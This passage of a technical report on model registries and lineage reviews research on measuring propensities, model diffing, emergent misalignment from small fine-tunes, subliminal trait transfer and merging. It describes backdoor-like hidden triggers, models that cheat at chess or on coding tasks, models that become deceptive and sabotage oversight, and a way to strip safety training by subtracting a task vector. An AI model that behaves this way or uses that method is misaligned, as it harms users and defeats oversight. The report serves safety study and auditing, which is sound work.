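A capability profile, like Google DeepMind's capability trigger, can miss a change in what a model tends to do, such as a loss of refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a profile of tendencies, or propensities, which they leave to future work.

Three of the four have since worked on a way to measure them. For an ability, more is better, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both fail. The probability of success is:

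P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that works for this question. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steep it is, and A scales the result so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the range. An evaluator asks many questions with different ranges and finds the θ that best fits the model's successes and failures. In the experiments, tendencies and abilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

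*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this from four tendencies to 28, with more than 8,000 test questions. The list comes largely from human psychology and includes risk aversion, agreeableness and need for power. The researchers have checked the questions but have not yet measured any model with the full set. When a second language model estimated the range for each question, its estimate was identical to the intended range for 30.5 per cent of questions and within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The questions therefore look usable but imprecise. A safety team would also need tests for conduct that the list doesn't directly name, such as refusing harmful requests.

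*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes tests of whether a model seeks more resources than its task requires, accepts being stopped or changed, and refuses harmful requests. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model to confirm that the measured difference was zero, then fine-tuned models on known amounts of harmful advice to see how small a change the tests could detect. The tests reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

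In Kaplan's tests, a single overall score missed the change because it was concentrated in particular tendencies, so a developer should report each tendency separately. One model's answers looked normal when it reasoned before answering but showed a clear change when Kaplan switched reasoning off. The developer should therefore test with reasoning on and off, and the registry entry should record the setting.

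### Searching for unexpected differences

All these tests measure differences that someone thought of in advance. Model diffing instead searches for whatever has changed between two models, much as programmers review the lines that differ between two versions of a program. The search can be hard. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing exercises in which some teams failed to find a model's hidden biases after tens of hours of work.

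*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

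Applying this method to the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview revealed changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. That matters to a customer whose software parses the answers, though probably not to a safety team.

The method also worked on a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. It identified the harmful advice, which appeared on only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts. At that rate, a spot check of 50 prompts would have an 18 per cent chance of missing it.

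Ordinary prompts may never reveal a rarer change. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts, looks at both models' answers and decides what to try next. The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models. On subtle planted changes, it nearly always did better than an agent that could see only one model. When comparing real models, it found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied with potentially unsafe requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite refused.

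Both methods failed on the same test case, a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers, but not the assumption itself. Google DeepMind blames the test model, because its side effects were more noticeable than the behaviour it was supposed to show. But a real fine-tune can have distracting side effects too, so a developer can't treat a failed search as evidence that there is no hidden change.

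**Amplifying the change.** A developer with access to both models' calculations can make rare behaviour more common. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* uses this formula:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

If post-training doubled the odds of a harmful token relative to its alternatives, setting α to 9 would multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Behaviour that would normally take tens of thousands of samples to find might then appear in a few dozen. The developer still has to check how often it happens without amplification.

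Researchers can also compare the models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for finding features that are present in only one of two models, even if their architectures differ. Researchers used it to find a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models and one for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. An older method, which Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, separates the effect of new training data from the effect of changes in the model. It requires two checkpoints of the same model and their training data, which the original developer normally has.

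Internal comparisons can produce false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning may change how a model represents an existing concept, and the software can wrongly flag this as a new concept. Even a new feature may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Each flagged feature is therefore a hypothesis that researchers still need to test.

Model diffing describes how two models differ but doesn't measure by how much, so a developer can't apply a threshold directly to its results. The developer can, however, turn a description into a test. For example, if diffing suggests that a new version is more likely to answer unsafe requests, the developer can write several hundred such requests, run both versions on them, and calculate the difference in how often they answer, with its margin of error.

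## Experiments on fine-tunes and adapters

Every compute threshold described so far, from Europe's one third to the 15 per cent that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, is based on the assumption that more training changes a model more. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models on small datasets and measuring what changed. Their results mostly show that compute is a poor measure of change. A tiny fine-tune can greatly alter a model's behaviour or ability, and two fine-tunes that use the same amount of compute can have very different effects. Compute is a better measure for the largest modifications, some of which now use more compute than the original training did.

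### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and showed that it isn't specific to code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions stayed aligned.

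These fine-tunes take almost no compute. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The largest was DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, which they trained once through 5,400 examples in 43 steps. DeepSeek had pre-trained V3, the model that V3.1 builds on, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The number of parameters cancels out of C = 6 × P × D, so if an average example is 300 tokens long:

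(5,400 × 300) / (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

Training Schreiber and Goldstein's adapter took at most about a ten-millionth of the original compute. The true figure is lower because an adapter leaves the original weights fixed, so the software doesn't have to work out corrections for them. To reach one third of the original compute, they would have needed about three million times as much data.

Training on insecure code had a large effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. Versions of the model completed neutral sentences about topics such as power, harm and deception, and a second model scored each completion from 0 to 10. In two training runs, the version trained on insecure code scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than one trained on secure code.

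### Equal compute, different results

That comparison is also evidence against compute as a predictor, since both versions had the same number of examples and steps. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts an even closer control by Betley and colleagues, who kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, but a rule based on compute would treat the two fine-tunes as the same.

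Fine-tuning on identical data can give different results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code again with the learning rate cut to 3 per cent of the default. A lower learning rate makes each change to the weights smaller but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The model kept 97.7 per cent of its skill at the narrow task, while its alignment gap with the secure-code version shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

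The form of the fine-tuning data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to emergent misalignment and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did.

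The largest controlled comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets with one recipe, which gave 104 adapters, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each kind, they calculated:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

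A model that deceived in 20 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards would have a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. With the same data, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes about five times as much compute as training the 14-billion-parameter Ministral, yet Llama changed only about half as much. (Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so part of its shift may be lost competence.)

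Within a single training run, compute is a better guide. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rises as the model's error on the narrow task falls. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average before any misalignment appeared. A developer that trains for longer with the same recipe can therefore expect more of the same change. This supports calibrating one training method at a time, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, but a limit that works for one dataset may not work for another.

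A fine-tune probably needs so little training because it strengthens bad behaviour the model already learned in pre-training. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a toxic character and grew stronger after every fine-tune that caused misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a similar explanation. Blocking a small set of such patterns during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent. The compute used for a fine-tune is therefore a poor measure of its effect.

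### How reliable the effect is

Emergent misalignment occurs, but less consistently than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected because they gave interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models, only two showed the effect in both training runs, three in one run, and seven in neither.

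*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless data about tastes in art and on crude toilet humour. By the usual test, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of their coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. An earlier study found 4 per cent after training on deliberately insecure code. Either harmless data can cause the effect, or the test counts several per cent of ordinary answers as misaligned. In both cases, a developer can't conclude much from a rate of 5 per cent without a control.

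Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and it grew with size. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Their choice of datasets may explain why smaller models changed so much, because bad advice tends to have a stronger effect than insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned on their test, but some of the test's questions are about safety and so resemble the training data.

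As in Kaplan's tests, a single score can miss a change. Domingues and colleagues gave all their adapters the original eight questions as well as their own tests. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code adapters had a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but their discrimination shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of adapters with identical rates on the questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

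### How small an adapter can be

Adapters make it easy to test another of the proxies that Pacchiardi and colleagues list, the number of parameters a modification changes. A model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices, and LoRA, the common adapter method, adds to each matrix W the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + γBA

γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter trains 262,144, and a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192.

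According to Domingues and colleagues' review of earlier work, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Small adapters can also teach useful skills. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium datasets of instructions and reasoning, adapters with enough capacity learned as fast as full fine-tuning did and ended with about the same prediction error. Low-rank adapters fell behind when the dataset held more information than they could store.

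In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information each attempt provides. A grader that marks answers only right or wrong gives at most one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of an eight-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to store that information.

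Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further by making many matrices share the same few trained numbers. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion. It then solved 91 per cent of the school-level word problems in a benchmark called GSM8K. The paper gives the original model's score as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 in another, so the gain on this benchmark is unclear. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is a better guide:

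| Parameters trained | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all of the model's parameters. This comparison is approximate because the scores before training and after full training come from an earlier study. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training, in which case the training mostly brought out an ability they already had. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

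The number of trained parameters is therefore no better than compute as a general measure of how much a model has changed. It doesn't measure compute either, since the 13-parameter result on GSM8K still required the model to generate about 90,000 answers during training (7,500 problems, four attempts each, over three passes).

These results are a good reason for a developer to include adapters in its registry, even though they are small files that can be removed at any time. Thinking Machines points out that one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them at the same time for different requests. Two customers of the same base model may therefore get answers from what are, for safety purposes, different models. The record of which checkpoint answered each request has to name the adapter too.

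### How much ability a little training can add

Changes in ability are easier to compare with compute, because compute can serve as the unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose. Suppose a model trained with compute C improves after a modification, and an unmodified model would have needed compute C′ to do equally well. Then:

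compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a fine-tune of a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP has a gain of 5, the result performs in that area like a model trained with 1.5×10²⁷. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for techniques that other researchers had published. These are five of the ones that involve training:

| Technique | Extra training, as a share of the original compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
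|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: learning to use a web browser | About 0.01% | More than 13 on a question-answering benchmark |
| Toolformer: learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | About 0.1% | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| InstructGPT: learning to follow instructions | About 0.31% | More than 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 2.5% | About 10 on a range of benchmarks |
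| Training on carefully cleaned scientific data | About 10% | About 5 in science and engineering; more than 67 in mathematics |

The compute used by the techniques in the table varies a thousandfold, but the gains don't increase with it. All of the techniques also fall below both the European threshold of one third and the 15 per cent threshold that Villalobos, a co-author of this study, later proposed with Pistillo.

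Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The models are from 2023 or earlier, and some were small. An improvement equivalent to 20 times as much pre-training in one area is also much less useful than actually doing that pre-training, which improves nearly everything. But a narrow gain can still worry a safety team if it is in hacking or biology. Davidson and colleagues warned that cheap improvements of this kind let far more people extend a frontier model's abilities than could afford to train one.

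### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Post-training used to take a tiny share of a developer's compute. DeepSeek devoted 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours to it, about 0.2 per cent. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that teaching a model to reason typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The largest training runs of the time took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

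The share has grown since, at least at some companies. The clearest example is Cursor, which makes a coding tool and builds its Composer models on open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes further pre-training and reinforcement learning on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a launch graphic attributed about 85 per cent of the model's total compute to Cursor's own training.

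If a modification takes a share s of the total, its ratio to the original compute is s / (1 − s). The ratio reaches one third when s is 25 per cent. For Composer 2.5 it is:

0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7

That is 17 times the European threshold. The 85 per cent figure comes from a second-hand description of a graphic and combines pre-training with reinforcement learning, but even a large error would leave Cursor well above the threshold. An earlier version, Composer 1.5, may have exceeded it too. The consultancy Digital Applied relays a statement that post-training for that version took more compute than pre-training its base model. So the one-third criterion does identify some real models, and this is sensible because Moonshot's test results would be a poor guide to a model that has had most of its training elsewhere.

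The one-third threshold may catch more derivatives in future. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. At 32 per cent, the ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training is 0.47, which is above one third. A model this small, trained in an artificial setting, can't give the right figure for a frontier model, but the increase is consistent with what companies are doing.

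There is little public data from the largest developers, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises one comparison that OpenAI recently published. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pre-training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A registry that grouped models by pre-training quality would have put these two together.

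### Most small fine-tunes change little else

These experiments were designed to find large effects. Ordinary fine-tunes, such as those that teach a model a company's writing style or invoice layout, probably do much less outside their task. The controls support this. Domingues and colleagues trained matching adapters on harmless answers for 12 of their 13 datasets, and the average shift in bad behaviour was close to zero. Even harmful data often had little effect. The 13 adapters for Qwen3.8-27B raised its overall rate of bad behaviour only from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent.

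If each of those adapters counted as a distinct model, the developer would have to write 13 assessments with the same conclusion as the original. Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of modified Llama models, so such a rule would quickly fill a registry with trivial entries. It could also count the same behaviour more than once. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 200 harmless examples, which fully suppressed the misalignment. The registry would list the original, misaligned and retrained versions as three distinct models, although the original and retrained versions behaved alike on this test.

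There are exceptions, and they are hard to recognise from the training data alone. Small fine-tunes can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes even when the data is harmless. Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, so a quick look through a dataset could miss the more harmful kind.

It therefore makes sense to run the same short set of tests on every fine-tune, however much compute went into it, and assess it separately only if it fails one. A developer with access to the model's internals can add a check that uses fewer resources. Wang and colleagues could distinguish the misaligned models from the others by the activity of the toxic-character pattern, sometimes before the misalignment showed in the models' answers.

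### Frontier models trained in-house

These results are harder to apply to a leading developer's own post-training, because most of the experiments add one small dataset of only bad examples to a finished model, whereas a developer mixes many kinds of data and usually continues training afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the proportion of wrong answers in the mix, and their result with 200 harmless examples suggests that later stages could erase a problem from an earlier one. Later stages could also hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts. A developer should therefore keep the intermediate version on record, especially if it has already generated training data for other models, because that data can pass on its traits.

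In an experiment closer to in-house conditions, Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks during reinforcement learning. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious, so a developer that tested only for blatant malice would have passed them.

Another limitation is that the best-known results are for GPT-4o, which is several generations old. The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' comparison, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had the smallest average shifts, which may mean that newer training methods make models more robust. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters left much of it untouched, which could also explain its small shift. Gemma-4-31B, despite its low average, shifted by 0.425 in deception.

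For ability, the trend may go the other way. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95 per cent of their best performance. If that holds at frontier scale, the smallest modification that matters will shrink as models grow, while a threshold set at a fraction of the original compute will rise. Only frontier developers can check this at full scale, by fine-tuning one of their models on datasets of different sizes and measuring how much each result differs from the original.

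## Experiments on distilled and merged models

A fine-tune or adapter starts from one existing model, so a developer can place it in a family tree by tracing its weights. This doesn't work as well for distilled students and merges, because a student can get its most important abilities from a teacher whose weights it doesn't contain, and a merge has several parents.

### What a student gains from its teacher

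The best-documented early case of distillation is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 worked answers. R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, solved 28.9 per cent. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled models did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

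The students were cheap to make. An average answer was 5,355 tokens long, so the dataset held about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student went through it two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter student, three passes took:

6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 1.3×10¹⁰ ≈ 2.5×10²¹ FLOP

That is about 1,400 chip-hours at the speed the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100. DeepSeek spent another 5,000 chip-hours creating the dataset, which it also used for R1, and 142,000 on the reinforcement-learning models R1-Zero and R1. None of these figures includes pre-training.

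As a modification of the Qwen model, the student is far below the one-third criterion. Its three training passes total 13 billion tokens, so it would meet the criterion only if Alibaba had pre-trained the original on fewer than 39 billion tokens, and modern base models use trillions. The student's reasoning came from DeepSeek, but a registry that tracked only weights would list it as a minor variant of Qwen2.5 with no link to R1.

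Recording R1 as the teacher of the six distilled models would be slightly wrong. DeepSeek generated the roughly 600,000 reasoning answers in their training data with an unreleased checkpoint from R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. Its older model V3 helped judge some of those answers and write some of the other 200,000 examples. DeepSeek then trained both the final R1 and the six distilled models on this dataset, so R1 is more like their sibling than their teacher. If the unreleased checkpoint had a fault, all seven models could have learned it.

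### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The models distilled from R1 learned to reason from examples of reasoning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distilled models can also pick up traits that the training data doesn't appear to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every answer that isn't purely numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. In one of the paper's own experiments, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter on 25,800 lists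 from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87 per cent of the time.

A student model can pick up skills from unrelated training data, as well as simple, harmless preferences such as a love of cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count the letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. They then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, removed anything related to counting or spelling, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. This student's accuracy rose to 59.8 per cent, almost half of the teacher's gain. In a version of the experiment with a weaker effect, a control student trained on the original model's own answers to the same requests did not improve.

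Two of their other results are more worrying for a safety team:

- **A hidden trigger.** The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its number lists did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names or no names.
- **Cheating.** The researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model.

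The students always performed worse than their teachers, and they barely learned some skills. When the task was to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a student trained on the teacher's text learned only the answer format. It learned part of the task when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text.

### Why a shared starting point matters

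Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. A simplified version of the argument needs only a few lines. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and a small amount of training moves the teacher to θ₀ + d. The student now trains to match the teacher's output on some input, which can be anything. If J is the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight, the two outputs differ by about Jd. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

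s = η JᵀJd

η is the learning rate. To check whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together, weight by weight, and add up the results:

s · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. If the teacher's change was a step that reduced its error on some task, the student's error on that task won't rise, as long as both steps are small. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student's J has no fixed relationship to d, so the guarantee no longer holds.

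The theorem gives the direction of the effect but no minimum size, and it holds only for small changes. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) tested how small the changes must be, using networks that recognise handwritten digits. When the researchers raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the teacher still got about 95 per cent of digits right, but the student's accuracy fell from about 50 per cent to chance because the teacher had moved too far from their shared starting point. Two heavily retrained descendants of one base model may therefore pass traits to each other less strongly than two lightly fine-tuned ones would, though nobody has established how much retraining this would take in a frontier model.

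The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small Pythia models of 160 million parameters, which let them vary the random starting weights and the order of the pre-training data separately. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

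| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is far stronger when models share a base model, but it can occur without one. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models, so transfer through numbers between unrelated models is probably weak and unreliable.

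A shared base matters less when the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities, as in the distillation DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the teacher's probabilities include a score for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

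### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on a particular choice of adapter. They found that it was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak at medium ranks to the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had not adjusted for each rank. With the learning rate adjusted, the smallest adapters transferred the most. Full fine-tuning transferred almost nothing from 25,800 examples but worked with far more data. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, so the effect is not just an artefact of adapters.

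Nief and colleagues have stronger evidence that the effect is fragile. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With the same prompt at test time, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. A developer should therefore test a student under both the system prompt used in training and the one customers will get, because a trait that is obvious under one prompt can be nearly invisible under another.

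These experiments mostly involve small models and artificial traits, and a real training mix would contain data from many sources. But two ordinary training choices, small adapters and large generated datasets, strengthened the effect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in models that process images.

### What lineage should include

If traits can pass through data that looks clean, reading the data isn't enough to know what a student model may have inherited. A model's lineage should therefore include the source of any generated training data as well as the source of its weights. This is especially important for DeepSeek's V4 specialists and V4-Pro, because they came from the same pre-training run and transfer is strongest between models that share one.

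In one method that Feng and colleagues studied, a model with a hidden preference writes none of the training data and only helps to choose examples from an existing dataset. A student trained on those examples can still acquire the preference. The registry should therefore list every model that wrote, scored or selected a student's data.

A checkpoint's name may not be enough to identify a teacher model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the teacher has the same weights as the original model and prefers owls only because it is instructed to. A record that named the checkpoint but omitted the instruction would miss that preference.

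The record should also include data from unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which ordinary, concise answers transferred a bias from one model family to another, and none of the tested defences reliably detected it. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models often found traces of the bias by reading the answers, so careful inspection helps with this kind of data.

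A developer can't list every model that contributed to text on the public web, but it can record the data it generates or buys. A student trained on a teacher's data doesn't necessarily have the teacher's faults or need an entry as a distinct model. When a fault appears in a teacher, the developer can first check the students that share its base model, then the others.

### How merging works

The simplest way to merge models is weight averaging. Suppose a particular weight is 2.0 in a base model, 2.6 in a fine-tune for coding and 1.8 in a fine-tune for safety. The average of the two fine-tunes is:

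0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.2

Software repeats this for every weight. A developer who cares more about coding could use 0.7 and 0.3 instead, which gives 2.36.

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made. The coding fine-tune changed this weight by +0.6 and the safety fine-tune by −0.2, and the full list of such changes for one fine-tune is its task vector. Adding both to the base gives:

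2.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.4

Scaling both changes by half would give 2.2, the same as the average. The two changes in this example have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. A method called TIES-Merging tries to limit such conflicts. According to *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024), it drops the smallest changes and then deals with disagreements over sign.

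Subtracting the safety change from the merged weight gives 2.4 − (−0.2) = 2.6, the coding model's weight without safety training. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that anyone with the right task vector can use this method to recover an unaligned version of a safety-tuned model.

Merging two models by averaging their weights takes almost no compute. For models with 111 billion parameters, it requires two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 3.3×10¹¹ operations in total. Running one such model takes about 2.2×10¹¹ operations per token, so the merge uses about as much compute as generating one and a half tokens.

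A compute-based rule therefore has almost nothing to measure. The European guidelines add the parents' compute, but this doesn't distinguish between merges of the same parents. A merge that is 90 per cent coding model and 10 per cent safety model has the same total as one with the proportions reversed, although the two may behave very differently.

### Whether a merge keeps its parents' abilities

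Cohere, a Canadian developer, made merging central to the 111-billion-parameter commercial model described in *Command A* (2025). It trained a general instruction-following model, then made six experts from it, for code, safety, mathematics, several languages, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. Cohere averaged the six, trained six new experts from the result, averaged those, and finished with a stage it calls polishing. Counting the final model, this process produced 16 models from one base, which count as a single model under the European rule.

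The merges kept most of the experts' abilities. Scores fell by an average of 1.8 per cent, and most were within 2.5 per cent of the best expert's. Code scores fell the most. Cohere tried more complicated methods, including task vectors, and found no significant improvement over averaging.

To achieve this, Cohere started all six experts from the same model and gave each some data from the other fields to keep them compatible. It also tried merges that left out one expert at a time, to find any expert that damaged the others. But *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), which covers merging models that other people have already fine-tuned, concludes that merging is not universally reliable and recommends that developers document merged checkpoints.

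Cohere used about 500 measurements to guide the final model and found that testing candidates took more resources than merging them. It could create a new candidate by changing the proportions of the parent models. The registry doesn't need a full entry for each candidate, because a list of its parents and their proportions is enough to rebuild it. This remains true after repeated averaging. If a developer averages A and B equally and then averages the result equally with C, the final model is a quarter A, a quarter B and half C.

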